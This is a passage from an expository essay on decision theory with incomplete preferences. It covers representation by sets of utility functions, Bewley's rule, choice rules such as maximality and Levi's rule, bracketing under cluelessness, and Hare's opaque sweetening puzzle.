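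The last step uses geometry. If a change lies outside a closed convex cone, a flat boundary separates the two, so some linear function is at least zero on the whole cone and negative on that change. A linear function of changes in probability amounts to an assignment of utilities to outcomes. So whenever A is not weakly preferred to B, some utility function respects all the agent's preferences and gives A less expected utility than B. The set consists of all the utility functions that respect her preferences. If her preferences are complete, the cone is half of the space of changes, and the set contains only one function, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

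As we saw, if coffee has utility 0 and tea utility 1, the cocoa drinker's two preferences place the utility of cocoa, c, between 0.25 and 0.75. If her only other preferences are those that follow from these two by the axioms, the set contains a utility function for each c from 0.25 to 0.75. She then has a gap between cocoa and a lottery with even chances of coffee and tea, since the lottery's expected utility of 0.5 is more than c for some of the functions and less for others.

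More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. The two functions with c = 0.25 and c = 0.75 represent the same preferences as the whole range, because any comparison on which those two agree comes out the same way for every c in between. In general, as McCarthy and colleagues show, two sets represent the same preferences when they generate the same functions through sums, positive multiples, added constants and limits. It would therefore be a mistake to count the functions as if each were a hidden point of view, since the cocoa drinker's preferences don't determine whether she has two or infinitely many.

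### Mira's weights

Mira's interest in either good stays steady and she is neutral toward risk, so each function that represents her should be a straight line in matchsticks when her marbles are held fixed, and a straight line in marbles when her matchsticks are held fixed. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that every function must then have the form ax + by plus a constant, where x is the number of matchsticks, y is the number of marbles, and a and b are positive.

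This is because the lines for nine and ten marbles would cross if they had different slopes, and on one side of the crossing the function would rank ten marbles below nine with the same number of matchsticks. But Mira always wants more marbles, so the lines must be parallel, and a matchstick adds the same utility however many marbles she has. This result is an idealization, because the proof assumes that the lines continue forever, while Mira's steady interest was only supposed to hold at a small scale.

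The simplest set contains all functions ax + by with a and b positive. The table applies this set to several trades, alongside a narrower set in which a marble is worth at least a third of a matchstick and at most three.

| Trade | Utility compared with (0, 0) | All positive weights | Marble worth ⅓ to 3 matchsticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a | Preferred | Preferred |
| (4, -2) | 4a − 2b | Gap | Gap |
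| (5, -2) | 5a − 2b | Gap | Gap |
| (7, -2) | 7a − 2b | Gap | Preferred |
| (-2, 4) | -2a + 4b | Gap | Gap |
| (-1, 100) | -a + 100b | Gap | Preferred |

Suppose the set contains every utility function ax + by with positive weights a and b, and one option is preferred to another only if every function ranks it higher. Then (4, -2) and (0, 0) are incomparable, because (4, -2) ranks higher when b is less than 2a and lower when b is more than 2a. Improving (4, -2) to (5, -2) adds a to its utility on every function, but this only moves the break-even point to b = 2.5a, so (5, -2) and (0, 0) are still incomparable.

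But this set makes Mira too hesitant. It includes functions on which a matchstick is worth more than a hundred marbles, so it leaves a gap at (-1, 100), a trade she happily accepts. It yields a preference only when a trade takes away neither good. The narrower set fits her better. If a marble is worth at least a third of a matchstick, a hundred marbles are worth more than 33 matchsticks, so she readily gives up one matchstick for them. Lederman describes sets of this kind with two downward-sloping lines through (0, 0), where the preferred trades lie above both. The range must not be too narrow either, since if a marble were worth at most two matchsticks, Mira would already prefer (4, -2) to (0, 0).

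Every function in either set assigns a fair coin flip between (4, -2) and (-2, 4) the same value as the flip's average, (1, 1).

The case also shows that different sets of utilities can represent the same preferences. The two functions x and y, one counting only matchsticks and the other only marbles, represent the same preferences as all the positive weightings. Neither is a function of Aumann's kind. For example, x gives (0, 1) and (0, 0) the same utility, although Mira prefers the extra marble. McCarthy and colleagues show that if a set of utilities represents the preferences and there is at least one function of Aumann's kind, then a set made up entirely of such functions also represents them. For Mira, we can build such a set by adding ever smaller positive multiples of x + y to x and to y.

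### When the probabilities are unknown

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. Truman Bewley, in work that circulated from 1986, considered an agent who has a single utility function but no single probability for some events. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes his rule. The agent has a set of probability distributions, and she weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great under every distribution in the set.

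Suppose a bet pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, the agent's set contains every probability of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, and her utility is proportional to money. The bet is then worth between $40 and $60. She prefers it to a sure $30 and prefers a sure $70 to it. She has a gap between the bet and a sure $50, and the gap remains if the prize rises to $101, because the bet is then worth between $40.40 and $60.60. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that she keeps what she has unless she prefers something else.

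Known chances can remove such a gap. Suppose a second bet pays $100 if the candidate loses. It is also worth between $40 and $60, so the agent has a gap between each bet and a sure $49. Let a fair coin decide which of the bets she gets. If the candidate's chance of winning is p, her chance of winning the $100 is half of p plus half of 1 − p, which is one half whatever p is. The coin flip is therefore worth exactly $50 on every distribution, and she prefers it to the sure $49.

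Gilboa and colleagues contrast Bewley's rule with maxmin, which ranks each gamble by its lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities. Maxmin can compare any two gambles. Both election bets have a maxmin value of $40, so the agent prefers a sure $41 to either. However, maxmin violates Independence, which requires a half-and-half mixture of two tied bets to be tied with each of them. The mixture of the election bets has a value of $50. Gilboa and colleagues suggest using Bewley's rule for preferences that the agent could justify to others and maxmin for choices that nobody could convince her were wrong. The preferences she can justify can then remain incomplete, even though maxmin ranks all her options.

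### Gaps in belief and gaps in taste

Bewley's agent ranks any two prospects whose chances she knows, so all her gaps come from belief. Mira's gaps come from taste, since she has them even between outcomes that are certain. A person with a single probability distribution and gaps only in taste can always rank two bets that offer the same better prize and the same worse prize, because she prefers the bet that is more likely to win. A gap between two such bets must therefore involve belief, while a gap between options with known chances must involve taste.

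Many people have gaps in both their probabilities and their utilities, which makes their preferences harder to represent. Nau distinguishes two models, which differ in the preferences they assign to the agent. One combines every probability distribution in one set with every utility function in another. The other uses a set of fixed pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function.

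Suppose a farmer weakly prefers one option to another when the figures of both her advisers, Ann and Ben, support it. The worst contract she could get has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, but the advisers disagree about the utility of a medium-sized contract and the chance of a wet summer. Ann puts both figures at 0.2, and Ben puts both at 0.8. A gamble that gives the medium contract in a dry summer and the worst contract in a wet one has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for Ann and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for Ben. Both rank it above a lottery with a known 10 percent chance of the best contract and a 90 percent chance of the worst, which has an expected utility of 0.1. But if we combine Ben's probability with Ann's utility, the gamble's expected utility is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So the farmer prefers the gamble if we use each adviser's probability only with that adviser's utility, but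 she can't rank the two options if we also allow mixed pairs.

Pairs seem more faithful to the advisers, but they cause a mathematical difficulty. Any preference that Ann and Ben share also holds under the average of their expected utilities, so adding this average to the set changes none of the farmer's preferences. But the average is not a pair of one probability distribution and one utility function, because it makes the value of the medium contract depend on the weather. The contract contributes (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34 to the average in a wet summer and 0.16 in a dry one. Dividing by 0.5, the average probability of each kind of summer, gives the contract a value of 0.68 in a wet summer and 0.32 in a dry one.

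The cone argument produces convex sets, which contain all such averages, so it does not by itself yield a set of pairs. In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane obtained a set of pairs by starting from strict preference and using transfinite induction, an infinite step-by-step construction. Nau keeps the geometry and looks for axioms that would pick out the pairs. The standard candidate is state-independence, which requires that if the farmer prefers one contract to another given a wet summer, she also prefers it given a dry one. This is enough when preferences are complete, but Nau finds that when they are incomplete, it guarantees only that the set contains at least one pair. He therefore strengthens the axiom to obtain a representation by pairs alone.

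In 2012, Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella found a partial completeness condition under which the gaps in an agent's preferences come entirely from belief or entirely from taste. In 2013, Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni also allowed for both sources, but they took strict preference as basic and defined weak preference from it, as Karni and Vierø do.

### Why continuity matters more without Completeness

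The cocoa drinker violates the continuity condition given earlier, that if A ≻ B ≻ C, the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. She prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, but she is not indifferent between cocoa and any mixture of tea and coffee. As the chance of tea rises from 0 to 1, there is instead a range of mixtures for which she has a gap between the mixture and cocoa.

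Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own condition, the Archimedean axiom, requires only that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some mixture is worse. Mira's preferences violate this too if her set contains all positive weights. She prefers gaining a matchstick to her present holdings, and her present holdings to losing a marble. But if the offer of a matchstick carries even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a marble, she no longer prefers it to her present holdings, because on some functions in her set a marble is worth more than a million matchsticks.

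McCarthy and colleagues therefore study a different condition, mixture continuity. If every mixture of A and B that contains at least a little of A is preferred to C, then B must be weakly preferred to C. Any preferences represented by a set of utilities satisfy it, since on each function the expected utility of the mixture approaches that of B as the share of A shrinks. Together with Completeness and Independence, it guarantees a utility function, however many outcomes there are. Without Completeness, Independence and mixture continuity guarantee a set of utilities if the space of prospects has countably many dimensions, but not if it has uncountably many. The countable case covers Mira if she deals in whole marbles and matchsticks and every gamble has finitely many results.

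Their counterexample adapts a construction by the mathematician Victor Klee. In it, the agent does not weakly prefer to make a certain change, but uncountably many different bonuses could be added to it. For any n, she weakly prefers the change if it comes with any n of these bonuses, each at 1/n² of its full size.

For any utility function that respects these preferences, there is some number N such that infinitely many bonuses have a full-size value below N. Otherwise only finitely many would lie below each whole number, and the bonuses would be countable, which they are not. Any n of these bonuses, each at 1/n² of its full size, together add less than n × N/n² = N/n. This bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the function cannot assign a negative value to the change without bonuses. Every function that respects her preferences therefore assigns a value of at least zero to a change that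 she does not weakly prefer, so no set of such functions can represent her preferences.

This shows that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's closedness assumption cannot be weakened to mixture continuity, a question they had left open. McCarthy and colleagues rule out such cases with another axiom, countable domination. It requires that there be a countable list of improvements such that every improvement is at most finitely many times as large as one on the list. Together with Independence and mixture continuity, this axiom is sufficient, though not necessary, for a set of utilities to represent the preferences.

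These details affect how much the axioms support the theory. Lederman points out that if matchsticks and marbles can come in any fraction, none of the known sufficient conditions applies. One can still assume that a set of utilities represents Mira's preferences, and the functions ax + by show that this assumption is consistent. But someone who finds Independence and mixture continuity compelling has not yet been given a reason to accept it.

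### Several sets of probabilities

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, extend Bewley's rule to agents who violate Transitivity as well as Completeness. These agents have a single utility function and several sets of probability distributions. On the basic rule, which defines generalized Bewley preferences, the agent weakly prefers one gamble to another if every distribution in at least one of the sets supports this preference. A second rule instead requires each set to contain at least one distribution that supports the preference.

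For instance, suppose one group of pollsters puts the candidate's chance of winning between 0.2 and 0.4, while a more optimistic group puts it between 0.5 and 0.7. We can compare the $100 bet with various sure amounts:

| Rule | Bet at least as good as | Sure amount at least as good as bet |
|---|---|---|
| Some group is unanimous | $50 or less | $40 or more |
| Every group has some support | $40 or less | $50 or more |
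| Average of the two comparisons | $45 or less | $45 or more |

If one unanimous group is enough, the agent can compare any two of these options, but she weakly prefers a sure $41 to the bet and the bet to a sure $49. Transitivity would then commit her to weakly preferring $41 to $49. If every group must provide some support, this conflict disappears, but her preferences do not rank the bet against any sure amount strictly between $40 and $50.

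Nakamura and Yanagita prove that this opposition is general. Generalized Bewley preferences are complete exactly when, for some collection of sets, the agent accepts a preference that passes either test. They satisfy a weak form of Transitivity, which forbids reversals like the one between $41 and $49, exactly when, for some collection of sets, she requires a preference to pass both tests. If they are complete and also satisfy this weak Transitivity, she can average one gamble's advantage over the other across the two tests, which here gives the bet a single value of $45.

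Generalized Bewley preferences are a possible model for Dembo and colleagues' subjects, who violated completeness and transitivity together, but they can explain only part of what the subjects did. Such preferences rank all prospects with known chances completely and consistently, whereas the subjects who knew the odds made about as many conflicting choices as those who did not.

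## Rules for choosing when no option is best

A set of utilities represents Mira's preferences and gaps, but it does not determine what she should choose. Suppose she must either keep what she has, (0, 0), or take one of two trades, (4, -2) or (-2, 4). If her preferences were complete and transitive, at least one option would be optimal, meaning that she weakly preferred it to each of the others. But she has a gap between each pair, so none is optimal.

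An agent with incomplete preferences needs a choice rule, which takes any set of options and returns those she may choose. Seamus Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, distinguishes two readings of what such a rule returns. On the strong reading, the returned options are all equally good choices, while on the weak reading they are only what remains after removing the options she should avoid. For example, a vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu does not imply that the remaining dishes are equally good. Bradley suspects that agents with incomplete preferences may have to make do with weak rules.

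### Five ways to choose from one menu

We can compare the main rules using the narrower of Mira's two sets, on which a marble is worth between a third of a matchstick and three matchsticks. The table gives each option's utility, measured in matchsticks:

| Worth of a marble | (0, 0) | (4, -2) | (-2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0 | 3⅓ | -⅔ |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | -2 | 10 |

Maximality, the most permissive of the rules, allows every maximal option, meaning any option to which Mira prefers nothing else on the menu. She may therefore choose any of the three. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, think this is the right rule for someone who cares only about how good her options are. Forbidding an option when nothing better is available would require some consideration besides value. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura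 Consistency*, proposes a variant called Strong Maximality for preferences that may be intransitive as well as incomplete, but for transitive preferences like Mira's it allows the same options as maximality.

In the 1970s, Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is best on at least one function in the set. He had sets of probabilities in mind, but the rule works the same way for utilities. The trade (4, -2) is best when a marble is worth at most one matchstick, and (-2, 4) is best when it is worth at least one. Keeping (0, 0) is never best. If a marble is worth w matchsticks, the utilities of the two trades are 4 − 2w and -2 + 4w. Their sum, 2 + 2w, is positive, so at least one of the trades always has a utility above zero. The same holds for every function ax + by with positive weights, so adding more of these functions to the set would not make keeping (0,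 0) permissible.

Levi's rule therefore forbids (0, 0) when all three options are available. It permits (0, 0) when the only alternative is (4, -2), because (0, 0) is then best if a marble is worth more than two matchsticks. It also permits (0, 0) when the only alternative is (-2, 4), because (0, 0) is then best if a marble is worth less than half a matchstick. So Mira may keep what she has when we offer her either trade alone, but not when we offer her both.

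Under Bewley's inertia rule, Mira keeps (0, 0), since she prefers neither trade to it. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou 2012) states the rule for menus of any size: an agent who prefers something to the status quo switches to an option that she prefers to the status quo and that is not worse than any other option on the menu. If we improved the first trade to (7, -2), she would have to take it, because she prefers it to (0, 0) but does not prefer (-2, 4) to (0, 0). The rule is clear, but what it requires depends on her history. If she had started the day with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles, she would have to keep that collection instead.

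Another approach fills the gaps with a second, complete ranking. Gilboa and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that a decision will eventually be made, and a well-justified but incomplete ranking may have little influence on that decision. They compare the two kinds of ranking to criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits by default unless it can justify a conviction beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court has no obvious default, so it needs a way to decide every case, even when its reasons are weaker.

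Each of Mira's trades has a negative utility in the worst case, so completing her preferences by maxmin favors (0, 0), which Levi's rule forbids. If she instead completes them by weighing the two goods equally, each trade has a utility of 2 and she must take one of them. Both completions respect all her preferences over this menu, so those preferences do not determine which she should use. When the gaps in preferences come from taste, maxmin has a further problem, because the worst case depends on the unit used to measure utility. The worst case of (4, -2) is lower than that of (-2, 4) when measured in matchsticks, but higher when measured in marbles.

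A completion can also create cycles. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, describe someone who ranks policies by fairness and uses efficiency only when fairness does not rank two of them. Suppose A is fairer than C, but fairness does not rank B against either. If C is more efficient than B and B is more efficient than A, she prefers A to C, C to B and B to A. Maxmin avoids such cycles because it gives each option a single number.

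The remaining rule is to put the decision off. In Gerasimou's model, an agent chooses an option only if she prefers nothing on the menu to it and prefers it to at least one other available option. When no option passes both tests, she may choose anything in one version of the model and chooses nothing in another. None of Mira's three options passes, because she does not prefer any of them to another. But if we add (3, -2), an inferior version of the first trade, (4, -2) becomes the only option she may choose. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people do behave like this, choosing one of two hard-to-compare products more often after the experimenters add a third that is clearly worse than that one. But the rule is strange as advice to Mira, because (3, -2) gives her no information about whether four matchsticks are worth two marbles.

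Gerasimou distinguishes deferral from inertia. Someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies and stays uninsured is deferring, while someone who already holds one and keeps it may be showing inertia, or favoring the status quo. For Mira the result is the same, since she keeps her old collection if she chooses nothing.

Deferral also has limits. Manzini and Mariotti treat keeping two options open as a further option, and consider the axiom that an agent has a gap between two options exactly when she prefers keeping both open to settling on either. They admit that the axiom can fail when indecision is unpleasant. For example, a man on a first date may be unable to choose between a cheap bar and an expensive restaurant, but not want to worry about the choice during the film.

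For Mira, the axiom conflicts with another of their assumptions, that replacing both members of an open pair with options she prefers makes the pair better. This assumption implies that she prefers keeping (5, -2) and (1, 0) open to keeping (4, -2) and (0, 0) open. She also has gaps between (5, -2) and (0, 0) and between (1, 0) and (4, -2). If gaps always make waiting preferable, she prefers keeping all four options open to keeping either pair open. The axiom then implies a gap between the pairs, which contradicts her preference for the first pair. Someone with her gaps therefore cannot treat every one of them as a reason to wait.

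Here is what each rule allows:

| Rule | From (0, 0) and (4, -2) | From all three options |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Any |
| Levi's rule | Either | (4, -2) or (-2, 4) |
| Inertia, starting at (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Completion by the worst case | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Completion by equal weights | (4, -2) | (4, -2) or (-2, 4) |
| Deferral | Nothing | Nothing |

### Consistency across menus

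Amartya Sen formulated three conditions on how choices from different menus should fit together:

- **Alpha:** if you may choose an option from a menu, you may also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- **Beta:** if you may choose either of two options from a menu, then after further options join the menu, you may choose both or neither.
- **Gamma:** if you may choose an option from each of two menus, you may also choose it from the combined menu.

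Bradley illustrates alpha with a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak after hearing that the fish has run out. Neither maximality nor Levi's rule permits this kind of switch, because removing an option cannot make a remaining one worse compared with the others.

Both rules violate beta. From (0, 0) and (4, -2), Mira may choose either. If we add (5, -2), she may no longer choose (4, -2), but she may still choose (0, 0). This is the sweetening test applied to choices. For an agent who always finds something to choose, alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that such an agent satisfies this axiom exactly when she chooses as if from a complete and transitive ranking. Demanding beta as well as alpha therefore means demanding that she choose as if she had no gaps in her preferences.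 Violating beta is a fault only if there is an independent reason to think that gaps are a fault. Bradley does not consider the violation a fault, because two options can be good in different ways, and an option added to the menu may be better than only one of them.

Gamma is harder to give up. Maximality satisfies it, because if nothing on either of two menus is preferred to an option, nothing on the combined menu is. Levi's rule violates it, since Mira may choose (0, 0) from each pair but not from the triple. Thomas Schwartz proved in 1976, in a theorem that Gerasimou restates, that a rule that always allows at least one option satisfies alpha and gamma exactly when the options it allows are the maximal ones under some preference relation without cycles. No such relation can yield the choices that Levi's rule allows. Under that rule, Mira may not keep what she has when both trades are available,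 even though she prefers neither trade to keeping it.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) counts this against Levi's rule, which he calls the liberal rule, but he admits that maximality has the opposite defect. Maximality allows Mira to keep (0, 0) even though every way of settling the relative worth of marbles and matchsticks would make one of the trades better.

How serious that defect is depends on what the functions stand for. If "better" is vague, and each function is one acceptable way to make it precise, then it is definitely true that some trade is better than (0, 0), and Levi's rule is right to exclude staying put. If Mira's preferences have gaps instead, no weighting is the correct one. The functions then only represent her preferences, and different sets of functions can represent the same preferences, so Levi's rule can give different verdicts depending on which set we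 use. Suppose she must choose between (4, -2), (-2, 4) and (2, 1). The last option is best if a marble is worth one matchstick, but not if it is worth a third of a matchstick or three matchsticks. Levi's rule allows (2, 1) if we use the whole range of functions and forbids it if we use only the two at the ends, although both sets represent the same preferences. We can remove the ambiguity by always including every weighted average of the functions, but nothing in Mira's preferences requires this convention.

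If averages of the functions are included, and ignoring complications about limits, an option is best on no function exactly when some random mixture of the others has greater expected utility on every function. A coin flip between Mira's two trades has the same expected utility as (1, 1), which beats (0, 0). Under Levi's rule, she must therefore reject any option that would lose to a coin flip, even if she has no coin. Bradley rejects this because it is odd for an option's standing on one menu to depend on a larger menu nobody has offered. If she does have a coin and ought to prefer the flip to (0, 0), maximality also forbids her to keep (0, 0). But it is disputed whether she ought to prefer the flip when she prefers neither of its outcomes to (0, 0).

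Mogensen also argues that Levi's rule is too strict about unknown odds. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Mogensen objects that no single probability function favors both choices. The objection works only if one function must support both choices. Levi's rule and the maximality rule agree when applied to each choice separately, because when there are just two options, each is maximal exactly when it is best on some probability function (setting aside ties).

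### When almost everything is permissible

For the same reason, Levi's rule cannot help someone who finds maximality too permissive in a choice between two options. Maximality is more permissive when the set of weights is wider. If the set contains all positive weights, Mira may refuse to trade one matchstick for a hundred marbles, but on the narrower set she must accept.

This example is Bradley's, with numbers added. A coin has an unknown bias, and the agent's set contains every chance of Heads from 0 to 1. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands Heads, and another pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all do. If the chance of Heads is 0.9, the first bet is worth 90p and the second about 35p. The second is worth more only if the chance of Heads is above roughly 0.9989. Since the set includes such chances, maximality allows her to take the second bet. Without the extra penny, she would have to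 prefer the first.

Mogensen argues that donors are often in a similar position. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500. But saving lives also affects the size of the population, the environment and the pace of innovation, and we can't easily tell in which direction or whether the changes are good. If these effects matter far more than the immediate ones, and the evidence is consistent with a wide range of probabilities for them, granting the wish will have higher expected value under some reasonable probability function. Maximality then allows a donor who cares only about doing good to give to either charity.

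Kollin and colleagues put numbers on the case. There are three beneficiaries: the child whom the nets would save, the child who would get a wish, and future generations. Each cell gives their benefits in that order:

| | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10, 0, -100 | 10, 0, 50 |
| Wish | 0, 1, -100 | 0, 1, 50 |

If the donor pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, so the total expected benefit is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If she pays for the nets and the chance is p, the total is 60 − 150p. Suppose p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The total for the nets then ranges from −60 to 30, so she may choose either option. If her range for p stopped at 0.35, the total for the nets would be at least 7.5, and she would have to choose the nets.

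The most direct way to recover guidance is to argue for a narrower range. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who hold that the far future should dominate our choices, doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their case. For example, they think no reasonable set contains a probability function on which work to reduce risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident, because even well-meant efforts can backfire. Research on new pathogens might help someone build a weapon, and cuts in nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence. Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove that the range must be wide. His argument relies on the intuition that the evidence is too ambiguous to narrow it.

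Maxmin also gives an answer, but it requires the donor to pay for the wish, because the worst case for the nets is -60. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. He also cites Brian Weatherson's proof that maxmin can violate the attractive principle that if you would prefer one option to another whether you learned that an event will happen or that it won't, you should prefer it now.

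One could instead attribute the lack of guidance to the use of a set of probabilities, and insist on a single probability. Kollin and colleagues reply that whether a model accurately describes someone's beliefs does not depend on whether we like the choice rules built on it. This seems right, though it does not help the donor decide.

### Bracketing

Their own proposal, which has two versions, is to base the decision only on the consequences about which the donor is not clueless. Bottom-up bracketing sets aside each individual for whom it is unclear which option is better, and compares the totals for everyone else. Top-down bracketing uses the groups for which the comparison is clear and which cannot be enlarged without making the comparison unclear. It ranks one option above another if the first is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one.

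With p between 0.2 and 0.8, it is unclear which donation is better for future generations. Both versions set future generations aside and recommend the nets, which bring the two children a benefit of 10, compared with 1 from the wish. (In Kollin and colleagues' own example, the range starts at 0.3. The nets are then never better for future generations than the wish, so that comparison is clear and neither version gives a verdict.) Since the distant effects of our actions are usually the least clear, Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favors projects with near-term benefits.

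Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose an event E could have any probability from 0 to 1, and two options affect three people as follows:

| | If E happens | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

B gives a total of 20 whatever happens, and A gives 11. But it is unclear which option is better for the second person or for the third, so the rule ignores both people and selects A because it is better for the first. Top-down bracketing selects B because B is clearly better for the group as a whole, and Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason.

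The bottom-up verdict also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. If we count the second and third people as a single unit, B gives that unit 20 and A gives it 10 in either case, so the rule now chooses B. Kollin and colleagues allow the units to be people, episodes in a person's life or regions of space and time. We could insist that the units be people. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a 2026 essay under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, presents the rule as a person-centered response to cluelessness. But our choices affect who will be born, and it is unclear how to compare two options for someone who exists only if we choose one of them. Regions avoid this problem, though it is less obvious why a region should have a claim on us.

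Top-down bracketing has a different drawback. If we add a fourth person to the example who, like the first, gets 1 from A and 0 from B, the rule ranks A higher for the first two people together and for the last two, but B higher for all four. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because the second and third people together give a strong reason for B, which we miss when we consider them in separate groups.

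Brian Hedden objects to both versions of bracketing. If neither option is better for one person and they are not equally good for her, the reasons on each side do not exactly cancel, so a small benefit to someone else need not decide the matter. In the donation case, bracketing would still require the nets if the saved child gained only 1.1 and the other child 1, despite the enormous stakes for the future. Kollin and colleagues answer that Hedden assumes a view of how reasons combine that they reject, since on bottom-up bracketing an unclear comparison provides no reason either way. But this reply treats an unclear comparison as a tie, and sweetening is supposed to show that the two are different.

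Both versions can also produce cycles. Take two people, and again let the probability of E be anything from 0 to 1:

| | If E happens | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Option B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Option C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for the second person, so A ranks above B because it is better for the first person. For the same reason, B ranks above C. But C is better than A for the second person by at least 8, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so C ranks above A. Maximality would forbid all three options, since each has another ranked above it.

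Kollin and colleagues therefore replace it with a rule that forbids an option only if some other option ranks above both that option and everything that option outranks. This rule lets the donor choose any of the three, so in such cases bracketing gives no more guidance than maximality applied to her original incomplete ranking. They also revise top-down bracketing for sequences of choices, so that the cycle does not lead her to swap an option for a strictly worse one.

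## When every outcome might be slightly better: opaque sweetening

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. One gamble offers sweetened, or slightly better, versions of everything the other offers, with the same chances. But however the coin lands, the agent does not prefer what the sweetened gamble gives her to what the other would have given her. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. People who accept gaps in preferences disagree about it because two plausible principles lead to opposite conclusions.

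### Two boxes and a dollar

Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, uses holidays as the example. You have a preferential gap between a ski trip and a beach trip, and adding a dollar to either one does not make you prefer it. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes in which of two opaque boxes, then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. You know which box has the dollar, but not how the coin landed.

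| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | Ski trip | Beach trip |
| Sweetened box | Beach trip + $1 | Ski trip + $1 |

You may take one box home. Must you take the sweetened one?

Stochastic Dominance implies that you must prefer the sweetened gamble. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) states the principle in its usual form. For each possible outcome, we compare the gambles' chances of giving you something you like at least as much as that outcome. If one gamble's chance is never smaller, and is greater for at least one outcome, you must prefer that gamble.

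| Chance of something at least as preferred as | Plain box | Sweetened box |
|---|---|---|
| Ski trip | ½ | ½ |
| Beach trip | ½ | ½ |
| Ski trip + $1 | 0 | ½ |
| Beach trip + $1 | 0 | ½ |

Under Statewise Maximality, you compare the boxes one state at a time. If the coin landed Heads, the sweetened box contains the beach trip and a dollar, which you do not prefer to the ski trip in the plain box. If it landed Tails, the sweetened box contains the ski trip and a dollar, which you do not prefer to the beach trip. Since you do not prefer the contents of the sweetened box in either state, you need not prefer the sweetened box.

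The conflict depends on the gap in your preferences between the trips. If you were indifferent between them, the dollar would make you prefer the contents of the sweetened box in both states. If you preferred one trip, you would prefer the contents of the sweetened box in the state where it held that trip. Statewise Maximality would not apply in either case.

Hare also argues for the sweetened box using a third gamble, which Lederman calls its twin. The twin gives the ski trip and a dollar on Heads, and the beach trip and a dollar on Tails. You must prefer it to the plain box, because in each state it gives you the same trip plus a dollar. The twin differs from the sweetened box only in which side of the coin goes with which trip, so you should be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, you must prefer the sweetened box to the plain one.

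Anyone who thinks you may take the plain box has to reject a step of this argument. The natural step to reject is indifference between a gamble and its twin, on the grounds that it matters which results the two gambles give in the same state. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes Hare's puzzle as the basis of an impossibility result.

### Prospectism and deferentialism

Hare developed a theory for each verdict. According to prospectism, as Bales and colleagues explain it, you may choose an option exactly when it has the greatest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of your preferences. You prefer either trip with an extra dollar to the same trip without it, and every completion keeps that preference. The sweetened box therefore has more expected utility on every completion, so prospectism forbids choosing the plain one. Prospectism is close to Levi's rule, and I. J.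 Good and Paul Weirich proposed similar theories before Hare did.

We can check this with Mira's trades and the narrower of her two sets, on which a marble is worth between a third of a matchstick and three matchsticks. Let the plain gamble give (4, -2) on Heads and (-2, 4) on Tails. The sweetened gamble swaps these results and adds one matchstick to each, giving (-1, 4) on Heads and (5, -2) on Tails. Mira has a gap between the two gambles' results in each state. But if a marble is worth w matchsticks, the plain gamble is worth 1 + w matchsticks and the sweetened one 2 + w, so the sweetened gamble is worth one matchstick more on every function in her set.

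Deferentialism starts from the idea that you may defer to the preferences you would have if you were fully informed. In Lederman's formal statement, we may use a different utility function in each state. An option is permissible if, for some way of assigning functions to states, no alternative has greater expected utility. The functions need a common scale, so let each of them give (0, 0) a value of 0 and (1, 1) a value of 1. On Heads we can use the function on which a matchstick is worth 0.75 and a marble 0.25, and on Tails the one on which these numbers are reversed:

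| | Value on Heads | Value on Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sweetened gamble | 0.25 | -0.25 | 0 |

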